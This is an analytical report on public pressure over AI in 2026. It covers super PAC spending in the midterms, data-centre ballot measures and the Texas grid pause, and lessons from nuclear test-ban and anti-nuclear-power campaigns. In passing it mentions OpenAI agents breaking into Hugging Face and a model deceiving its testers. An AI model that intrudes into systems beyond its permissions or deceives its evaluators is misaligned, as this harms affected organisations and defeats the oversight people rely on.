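The industry tried to influence voters. Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, fought over AI regulation in the midterms. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces their method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that built up a huge fund in 2024, spent it against candidates who favoured regulation and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. Such a group can succeed by defeating only a few candidates if the others notice and avoid the subject.

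| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stronger safeguards | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws |
| Prominent donors | Dario Amodei | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 backed, 10 won | 48 backed, 41 won, with two races uncalled |

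Bloomberg reported the spending and results in an article carried by NDTV Profit just after the election. Public First campaigned for AI companies to be governed from outside, but it was not really a movement of outsiders. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of the money was spent on elections.

Other published totals look inconsistent with these, mostly because they count different things:

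- **Money raised.** Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives $125 million for Leading the Future and $80 million for Public First Action, half of it from Anthropic. Neither side spent all it had raised on candidates.
- **Primaries only.** Sledge found $50.7 million in the two networks' federal filings, before the general election.
- **Seats in Congress.** Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

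Bloomberg's two figures add up to at least $117 million, $38 million more than the tracker's. Some of the gap is spending on state contests, including more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. The rest may be spending that did not name a federal candidate, but the published figures do not show whether it was.

Leading the Future's 41 wins are weak evidence of its influence, because most of the candidates it backed in the general election were in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) repeats Intercept figures showing that the group had by then spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million.

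The money can still be useful. In a safe seat the primary often decides who goes to Congress, and Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes Leading the Future entering crowded Republican primaries in reliably Republican districts. Later donations may buy a hearing from the winner, but they didn't ensure that candidates followed the donors' wishes. Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's donors opposed, and Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats the network helped most, called for federal guardrails.

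The most expensive fight was over the congressional candidacy of Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. In the June Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Sledge gives a lower combined figure of $21.3 million.) Bores lost, but the industry gained little on policy because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The attack also made Bores far better known, and he told the Intercept that the spending had helped "to elevate the issue of AI".

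In the South Carolina Senate race, the super PAC network Leading the Future backed the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a heavily Republican state. Stan reports that two of the network's super PACs spent $4.8 million on Graham, roughly half of the network's general election spending, while NDTV Profit puts the figure at more than $4.1 million. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports over $2 million but covers only one of the two committees.

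### Why the election result proves so little

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won control of both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Many of them had campaigned against data centres or the technology industry. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

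But the same voters were angry about much else. CBS News describes the election as a referendum on President Trump, fuelled by economic frustration. In its exit poll, most voters said that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran had been the wrong decision. In a swing like that, many Democrats who talked about AI would have won without mentioning it, and Graham might have lost South Carolina even if the state had no data centres.

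In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics, so the link isn't just a result of opponents already being Democrats. But the survey doesn't show whether people's views on data centres or their voting preferences came first. Democrats had become the party associated with the issue over the previous year, and people may have adopted the views of candidates they already liked.

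Texas shows how hard it can be to infer voters' views on data centres from an election result. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had promised to make his state the "epicenter of AI development", then announced that it would issue no new data-centre permits. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who said the pause was "in name only". Voters may have punished him for supporting data centres, doubted that he had changed his position, or voted against Republicans in general.

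Politicians and donors provided better evidence before election day, because they acted on what they thought voters wanted and had a lot to lose if they were wrong. Abbott changed his position, other Republicans distanced themselves from unrestricted construction, and Leading the Future mostly stayed out of close races. They behaved as though AI might change votes, even if it changed few. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear going against voters more than they feared pro-AI spending.

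Even when lawmakers fear voters, a bill still has to pass Congress, where a determined minority can block a bill much more easily than a majority can pass one. Leading the Future's spokesman said any AI law would need 60 Senate votes, and Democrats were four short. By early December, more than two dozen House members from both parties had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and several Democrats were promising investigations. Lau and colleagues also cite a Semafor report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction.

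Those leaders were defending what the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call a policy monopoly, which is stable control over how people define an issue and which institutions may deal with it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) reviews their theory. Such a monopoly can keep policy unchanged for years while the issue stays on the agenda.

### Letters, walkouts and boycotts

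Campaigners can also try to influence the companies directly. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, has an unusually broad list of supporters, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the campaign group Pause AI. That breadth might impress a legislator, but there is no documented case of the declaration changing a developer's conduct.

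Anthropic and OpenAI could endorse the July staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", without doing anything differently, because it asked only the government to act. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, and its signers disagreed about what should follow. One Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. About six weeks after the letter, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access. The letter may have made those promises easier, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave other reasons.

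Irreplaceable, the group calling for a halt to frontier development, organised a national walkout on 20 October. The group's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement and Public Citizen. No turnout count or developer response has come to light. In early December the group began a seven-figure advertising and lobbying effort modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. It is too soon to expect results from this effort.

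 Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress, which moves slowly, time to write good legislation.

Irreplaceable wants a freeze now, but its plan, *Our Plan*, aims to have binding rules in place by 1 January 2030. The group plans to recruit supporters in 2026, build a coalition in 2027, make AI an unavoidable issue in the 2028 elections, and push a new president and Congress to act in 2029. If Amodei is right about how fast AI is speeding up its own development, much of what the group wants to prevent could happen before those rules exist.

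A boycott puts pressure on companies through revenue rather than votes. Boycotts are weak in this industry because developers are racing each other, and customers who leave one company over its safety record will probably take their money to a rival, which can spend it on training. That could reward a more careful company, but it would not slow frontier development unless customers left all the leading developers or made a common demand of them. Businesses that have built products on a model would also find it harder to leave than individual subscribers would.

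Employees have more leverage, because developers compete for a small number of researchers. The clearest result of staff pressure in 2026 was Brockman's decision to cancel a planned second $25 million donation to Leading the Future. He backed out after the Bores race, amid what NDTV Profit calls massive pushback from OpenAI's employees. Public attention had reached people he could not easily ignore. This changed an executive's donations, but not how OpenAI trained or tested its models.

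The year's most dramatic investor reaction worked against the critics. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after Jensen Huang resigned over the security scandal, and the board brought him back after Trump pressed it to. Congress appears to have got more from the company, which announced new measures to comply with export controls before Huang testified in December. They included a requirement that some overseas cloud providers verify where Nvidia's chips are. The timing suggests that the hearings contributed, though the Commerce Department was also tightening its rules. Nvidia supplies frontier developers but isn't one itself. Even so, this is one of the few cases in 2026 in which public scrutiny came just before a specific change in what a company did.

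### When attention fades

Even successful campaigners may not have long. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs argued that Americans rarely concentrate on one domestic problem for very long, even an important one that nobody has solved. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** The problem exists and may alarm specialists, but the public pays little attention.
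2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** People suddenly notice the problem and feel confident that society can solve it.
3. **Realising the cost of significant progress.** They learn that a solution would take a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups.
4. **Gradual decline of public interest.** Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the changes and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
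5. **Post-problem.** The issue enters a kind of limbo, with occasional revivals of interest.

In late 2026 AI looked most like an issue in the second stage. Few voters had yet had to weigh slowing the AI industry against the value of their pensions or competition with China, the sort of trade-off that ends the enthusiasm. But Downs did not think every problem went through the cycle. One feature typical of those that do is that most citizens do not suffer much from the problem (Simonpoli, 2023). If AI raises most people's bills or threatens their jobs, they will find it harder to lose interest.

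A critic of public pressure could still object that attention goes to the wrong harms. People can see data centres and electricity bills, but not a model deceiving its testers. The reasons people gave in the August survey support this objection, as does the public's muted reaction to Hugging Face, which safety researchers found far more alarming than any data centre.

A common argument is that public attention only has to last long enough to produce a law or an agency. Downs noted that institutions created at the height of public interest almost always persist. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this by coding 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or closed a federal organisation. In five policy areas where public concern had peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, this activity was on average 66% higher after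 the peak decade than before it. The busiest periods came during the peak of concern or immediately afterwards.

The average hides large differences between policy areas. In Peters and Hogwood's table, transport hardly changed, from about 20 events a decade before its peak to 22 afterwards. Housing, which also peaked in the 1940s but is not one of their five cases, returned to roughly its earlier level. Defence rose a great deal, but the Cold War is a likelier reason than public enthusiasm. They also acknowledge that a government can reorganise an agency without changing its policy. The study supports the claim that institutions tend to survive a loss of public interest, but it can't show that they keep solving the problem.

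Peters and Hogwood point out that Downs left it unclear whether the public learns the costs of a solution before or after the government acts. The order matters because a law that is already in place has officials and beneficiaries who will defend it when enthusiasm fades, whereas if the public learns the costs first, the law may never pass. Opponents of AI regulation therefore gain from delay, and one of them, Leading the Future, still had just over $20 million after the election.

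Even after public attention fades, a law tends to keep its focus on whatever worried the public when it passed. Congress could respond to public anger in 2026 by regulating electricity prices but not the training of frontier models. Campaigners who fear more serious harms have to get their provisions into bills that voters want for other reasons. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat whom Public First supported, has promised a similar combination of rules for chatbots, which already worry many parents, and federal technical standards for generative AI.

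## How local refusal of data centres constrains AI

A large data centre needs permission from several local and state bodies, so residents who object to one can act without waiting for Congress. In 2026, people across the United States put pressure on all of these bodies.

### Who can refuse what

| What the project needs | Who grants it | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | City council, township or county board | Force a referendum on a rezoning, write a ban into the city charter, recall officials |
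| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator, under a state commission | Press the governor or the commission |
| Air and other environmental permits | Usually a state agency | Object during the review, or sue |
| Water | Usually a city utility or water district | Vote for limits on daily use |
| Tax relief | City or county for local taxes, legislature for state taxes | Demand a public vote on large local subsidies |

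Zoning gives residents the most direct control. In February 2026 Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned four rural parcels for a proposed $6 billion data centre. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a referendum and filed 1,529 on 20 March, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In November at least 79% of voters chose to reverse each of the four changes.

Petitions can also fail on legal grounds. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the forms lacked legal descriptions of the land. A judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not hold a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives.

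Residents have much less say over the grid, but they can influence tax relief for data centres. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities estimates that these subsidies cost Texas and Virginia more than $1 billion each in lost revenue every year. At least 14 states do not disclose what theirs cost.

### The November ballot measures

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November, and 40 of the results favoured limits. In 27 of those, voters approved measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and in the other 13 they rejected proposals that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for certain developments.

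The 27 included five complete bans and 12 partial ones. Most of the partial bans in Ohio applied above 25 megawatts (MW), roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes and passed 11 of the 17 bans. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists them all:

| Type of measure in Ohio | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres, or on those above a set size | 11 | All passed, with 61% to 82% |
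| Referendum on a rezoning | 4 | Voters reversed all four |
| New zoning review for high-impact development | 2 | Both passed |
| Citywide vote required for each large project | 1 | Passed with 54.6% |
| Conditions on tax incentives, and noise rules | 1 | Passed with 87% |
| Referendum on an agreement with a developer | 1 | 82% opposed the agreement |
| Advisory question on allowing data centres | 1 | 87% said no |

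Moratoria, which temporarily stop construction, were on the ballot elsewhere. Some Illinois communities backed them (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, 2026).

Opponents' 40 wins out of 41 overstate how hostile the average town is to data centres. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) counted 38 of the year's measures in September. Citizens' petitions had put 31 of them on the ballot, mostly in places where opponents had already organised, and nine of the 38 were only advisory. Still, Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

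Local votes on data centres mainly affect future projects. State law often protects "vested rights", which let a developer finish what a council has already approved. Ohio has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, and WVXU expects most of those with permits to go ahead.

Campaigners therefore want statewide limits. The group Conserve Ohio hopes to put a constitutional ban on data centres above 25 MW to voters in 2027. It had about 150,000 signatures in mid-November and will probably need more than 459,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). The requirement is 10% of the votes cast in the last governor's race, so November's high turnout raised the number needed. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) found that 14 states had considered a moratorium by June. Maine's legislature passed one for data centres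 above 20 MW, but the governor vetoed it in April.

### Two towns that voted against data centres

Residents can win a vote and still get the data centre, as in Port Washington, Wisconsin. The city reached an agreement on 19 August 2025 for a $15 billion campus that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. It would cover 670 acres and need an estimated 3,500 MW, according to Ballotpedia News (2026).

A residents' group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, then gathered 1,000 signatures for a measure requiring the city to get voters' approval for any special tax district worth more than $10 million. Wisconsin cities subsidise developments through these districts, using the extra property tax from a development to pay the costs of attracting it. The measure passed on 7 April 2026 by 2,710 votes to 1,371, but construction was already under way and the measure covers only future districts. Business groups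 challenged it in court.

On 3 November, nearly 77% of voters in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, chose to ban data centres from the city. Smartland Energy had proposed a project worth nearly $1 billion, with a 150 MW gas power plant on 46 acres. It planned to sell the electricity to a data centre that another company would build on 100 acres next door. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that opponents feared for farmland and local infrastructure. Smartland said it respected the vote and would take time to evaluate the outcome. The ban does not mention power plants, but it blocks the data centre that would have bought the plant's electricity.

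### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the main Texas grid. His order (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026) required regulators to finish the audit before any project moved forward. The grid operator, ERCOT, responded the same day by stopping its first group study of large new customers and its approvals for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to switch on.

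The order probably did not apply to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's territory, including El Paso, or to projects that generate all their own power on site, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). A project like Smartland's, with its own gas plant, might have avoided the pause.

In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. That second pause ended on 16 November, weeks before the audit was due. The first permit afterwards appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised her own moratorium when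 she takes office in January.

The pause did get companies to answer questions. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that when the state's utility commission had earlier asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, only 28 replied. Once projects could lose their grid connection for not answering, 95% responded to a survey of more than 250 questions. The public will see few of the individual answers. ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish theirs, and KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by 3 December only six had indicated they might agree.

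Abbott's list of required information covers subsidies, power, water, effects on neighbours and ownership, but not what the computers will train or run. The pause applied equally to AI campuses and cryptocurrency mines.

### How much capacity local refusal stops

The most detailed count comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the figures for April to June. The two quarters total about $198 billion, compared with roughly $156 billion in all of 2025. However, these totals treat a project delayed by three months the same as a cancelled one, and may count a project twice if it was stalled in both quarters.

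The largest data-centre companies expected to spend $745 billion on capital projects in 2026. The total for blocked projects is about a quarter of that, but the two sums aren't really comparable because a blocked project's price may cover several years of construction.

Electrical capacity is a better measure, though converting dollars to capacity gives only a rough estimate. Developers estimated that a proposed 800 MW campus in Janesville, Wisconsin, would cost $8 billion. At that price, $198 billion would pay for about 20,000 MW, or 20 gigawatts (GW).

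Much of that capacity would never have been built anyway. By August, companies had asked to connect 474 GW to the Texas grid, more than five times its record peak demand. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it placed only 66.4 GW in its top tier, about a seventh of the August total. If the blocked projects were equally speculative, local opposition stopped or delayed closer to 3 GW of real capacity.

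For comparison, Meta has signed a deal for 7 GW of power for a single site in Louisiana. The Stargate campus built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, had six of its eight buildings finished by September, with a capacity of 618 MW. Local refusal may therefore have delayed the equivalent of between half a giant campus and three giant campuses. That could disrupt a developer's plans, but it would not stop the industry from growing.

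Even so, a 25 MW limit would be low enough to exclude any one of the six Abilene buildings, which average about 103 MW each.

### Where the projects go instead

Companies say they will build elsewhere, but there is little direct evidence that they do so because of local votes. The Cato Institute points to Google's $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia, without showing that any American refusal caused it. WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* quotes Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group with an interest in discouraging such votes, as saying that its members have "a lot of questions about Ohio’s attractiveness". No published count tracks where companies eventually built the projects that were refused.

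Some moves by data centre projects would be hard to detect. Companies may request power at several sites for the same project, which is why Texas now makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. If one town refuses, the company may choose another site where it has already requested power.

There is better evidence that companies are moving off the grid. The day after Abbott's order, legal advice in Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggested that developers in a hurry consider options that did not need an ERCOT connection. Kern finds that the Texas projects going ahead, such as Chevron's plant for Microsoft, tend to have their own power and a customer.

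Banning data centres from connecting to the grid can leave their neighbours worse off if companies run their own gas turbines instead. Tom's Hardware reports that 59 unpermitted gas turbines powering Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre released thousands of tons of pollutants into predominantly Black communities in Mississippi. Musk's company was not escaping a local ban, but a ban on grid connections elsewhere would encourage more companies to generate power this way.

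### Whether it is a legitimate brake on AI

Supporters can argue that local refusal is the public's only working veto over AI, because a town of a few thousand people can block a data centre, while Congress has given nobody the power to stop a training run. Some politicians openly link opposition to data centres with limits on AI. William Lawrence, newly elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Even the Cato Institute, which worries about lost capacity, thinks local communities should make these decisions, including decisions to refuse.

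It is harder to claim that voters were judging AI itself. People in Ohio told WVXU that they feared higher electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and secretive officials. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, says she does not oppose AI in general. These are good reasons to refuse a data centre, but a company could answer most of them by paying its full power costs, reusing its water and publishing its plans, without changing what AI it trains.

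Congress may remove some of the local objections to data centres. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, direct federal energy regulators to protect households from data centres' power and transmission costs.

Opponents of refusal also argue that it means giving up jobs. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce credits data centres with 69,600 jobs in the state in 2025, including construction work. Permanent jobs are fewer and harder to count. Oracle representatives promised 1,000 at Abilene, while the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100. A town that accepts a data centre takes on costs too. Kern reports that rents in Abilene have risen nearly 50%.

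A shortage of data centres also benefits the owners of existing ones. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports early signs that finished and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable because new limits protect them from competition. The richest AI developers can afford higher rents, while smaller firms may struggle to find capacity. Local refusal could therefore strengthen the companies that most worry safety campaigners.

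Local refusal of new data centres does nothing about computers that are already running. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran in existing data centres. A shortage of new capacity might still slow the next generation of models, and it would restrain several developers at once, which none of them can do alone. But it would affect them unequally, depending on who already had permits, and it would not require anyone to spend the extra time on safety.

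A council could try to get more in return for its approval, such as an outside audit of the models trained on the site. None of Ohio's 21 measures tried this, and a developer would probably challenge such a condition in court, since land-use conditions generally have to address a project's local effects.

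## What mass opposition changed in nuclear weapons and nuclear power

If a town refuses a data centre, the developer can still train any model it likes elsewhere. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and nuclear power faced similar limits for decades. They helped to win a treaty and break up a federal agency, and they kept two finished power stations from going into service. But governments often gave them something narrower than they had asked for.

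### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific with a yield of 15 megatons, almost twice what its makers expected. Radioactive dust, or fallout, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how tests like this one led to protests around the world. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made and tested American bombs, denied that fallout was harming anyone, although its internal studies had raised questions about strontium-90 in food.

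Strontium-90, a radioactive by-product of nuclear explosions, behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on soil, plants absorb it, cows eat the plants, and children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed measuring the exposure by collecting baby teeth. That December the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents in St Louis, began collecting them, according to its booklet *Baby Tooth Survey*. Volunteers organised collections in schools and eventually gathered more than 300,000 teeth. In 1963 the committee announced that children's uptake of strontium-90 had risen thirty-fold since 1951.

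The survey gave parents evidence about their own children that did not come from the agency running the nuclear tests. But its influence is easy to exaggerate. President Eisenhower announced a temporary halt to testing in August 1958, four months before the survey began, and the laboratory that measured the teeth did not open until 1961. The Missouri Encyclopedia still credits the survey, along with grassroots activism, with probably contributing to the halt.

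The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. On 1 November, women in 60 American cities went on a one-day strike. Organisers estimated that 50,000 took part, a figure that the movement's own historian could not verify. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) describes the milk boycotts and constant visits to members of Congress that followed, as well as a delegation of 50 to the disarmament talks in Geneva. The group kept no membership lists, so congressional investigators had none to seize. When the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned 14 of its leaders in December 1962, supporters made the committee look foolish by bringing their children and handing the witnesses roses.

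Meanwhile, the governments could not agree on verification. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so Washington wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. It lowered its demand from 20 inspections a year to 8 or 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than 2 or 3. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain finally agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Kennedy explained in his *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) that the treaty "prohibits only those tests that we ourselves can police".

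Two senior officials gave protesters much of the credit for the treaty. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, said that Women Strike for Peace, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy and the chemist Linus Pauling had persuaded the president. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, attributed the treaty to "persistent pressure" from leaders and movements worldwide, according to History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*.

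Declassified records show that Kennedy had other motives. He feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers, and he particularly wanted to stop or isolate China. Protest also had little effect on the timing. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. One activist, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, did help change Khrushchev's mind, but through private diplomacy. Cousins carried messages between the two leaders and helped write the speech that won Khrushchev over, according to PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*.

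Public opinion mattered again in the Senate. Kennedy told aides that ratification of the test ban treaty would be "almost in the nature of a miracle", according to *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, a Cambridge thesis. After a summer of campaigning by the White House and grassroots groups, the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The treaty reduced children's exposure to fallout. Strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half within four years, according to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. The public got rid of the tests that contaminated its milk, but the military chiefs had accepted the treaty on condition that testing continue underground, where it became routine and met the weapons laboratories' needs. John McCone, then chairman of the AEC, had suggested much the same bargain in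 January 1959 because he wanted to keep testing.

### The Nuclear Freeze

Randall Forsberg was a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm when she learned that talks on a full nuclear test ban had failed over the difference between seven inspections a year and three. According to Macmillan's excerpt from a history of the period, this made her wonder about arms control as a whole. In April 1980, by then an arms-control expert, she proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, an idea people could understand without knowing anything about missiles.

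Activists in western Massachusetts collected 12,000 signatures to put a nuclear weapons freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in November 1980. The freeze passed in 30 of the 33 local communities that voted for Ronald Reagan for president. On 12 June 1982 about 750,000 people marched to Central Park in New York, and that year voters in nine of the ten states with a freeze measure approved it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The resolution was not binding, and its supporters had accepted amendments that weakened it. Weeks later the House voted to release money for the new MX missile, and in October the Senate rejected a freeze.

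Internal White House papers show that officials took the nuclear freeze movement seriously. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar quotes a memo from the national security adviser calling the freeze perhaps the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". Another aide recommended adopting the word "freeze" to win over some of the movement's supporters. The administration set up a group to counter the campaign through the media. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles, which offered frightened voters an alternative to the freeze. Maar argues that the plan took away the campaign's momentum, while politicians who had used the campaign's popularity weakened its demands. Reagan won re-election easily in 1984.

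Historians disagree about what the movement achieved. Some recent biographers portray Reagan as having always wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and needing no prompting. Sceptics also point out that he never accepted a freeze. He kept to his "zero option", under which NATO would not deploy new American medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union eliminated its SS-20s. When Moscow refused, he deployed them. The treaty he signed in 1987 followed his proposal rather than Forsberg's.

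*Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018) draws on studies of both campaigns and finds that protest put arms control on the agenda, and that the administration began talks earlier than it had intended. Protesters had little effect on the details once negotiations began, but they could matter again when a treaty needed ratifying. Knopf's earlier statistical work, *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks. Protest tends to grow when war looks more likely, and the danger itself might lead governments to negotiate, so the statistics alone could not establish that protest led to the talks, but the memos make that explanation more believable.

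Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* uses Russian archives and interviews to argue that scientists and doctors in international peace groups also affected Soviet policy. If so, judging the movement only by Reagan's concessions would understate its influence.

Irreplaceable has copied the Freeze. The precedent gives groups that do this more reason to hope for negotiations than to hope that their own demand will be enacted.

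### An agency with two jobs

Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission a conflict of interest in 1954 by opening nuclear power to private companies. The agency had to encourage the new industry while licensing its reactors and keeping them safe. Strict rules raised costs for the companies it was trying to attract. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress, also strongly supported the technology.

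Citizens used the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) own hearings to challenge its reactor safety rules. In 1972, after small-scale tests gave worrying results, the AEC held hearings on emergency cooling, the system meant to flood a reactor's core if a pipe breaks. The Union of Concerned Scientists and local groups cross-examined witnesses for months, and experts from the government's own laboratories publicly doubted that the rules were adequate. The AEC tightened its rules in 1973, but the hearings had badly damaged its credibility.

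In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. In January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate body took over research and promotion. Critics of nuclear power had wanted such a split for years. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the White House also wanted an agency devoted to developing energy, and many supporters of nuclear power hoped that a separate regulator would license plants faster. Critics helped to discredit the old arrangement, but Congress replaced it when its supporters also had reasons to want a change.

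### Courts and votes

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote rules that let its licensing boards ignore those effects unless somebody raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to examine environmental costs itself at every important stage, even if no one objected. The AEC did not appeal, and it issued hardly any new licences for about 18 months while it revised its procedures. The lawsuit changed how the government decided on reactors across the country, but the Calvert Cliffs plant still opened in 1975.

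Austria had finished building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky put its opening to a referendum on 5 November 1978. The no side won with 50.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some conservatives probably voted against him rather than the reactor. He stayed in office and won a larger majority the next year. Although the vote was close and mixed up with party politics, parliament banned nuclear power within weeks, the plant never opened, and the policy lasted for decades.

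The Long Island Lighting Company announced the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York in the mid-1960s, at a projected cost of up to $75 million. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required workable evacuation plans for the area around each reactor. Long Island is narrow and crowded, and in February 1983 the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that the county could not be evacuated safely. Governor Mario Cuomo refused to approve a plan written by the company. Only the federal government had authority over reactor safety, but the county and state held up the licence for years by refusing to cooperate on evacuation planning. The company eventually sold the finished plant to the state for one dollar, after spending nearly $6 billion, much of which its customers had to repay.

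Shoreham's opponents found that the reactor's federal licence depended on local help, which gave the county far more power over the reactor than any town has over an AI model.

### Three Mile Island

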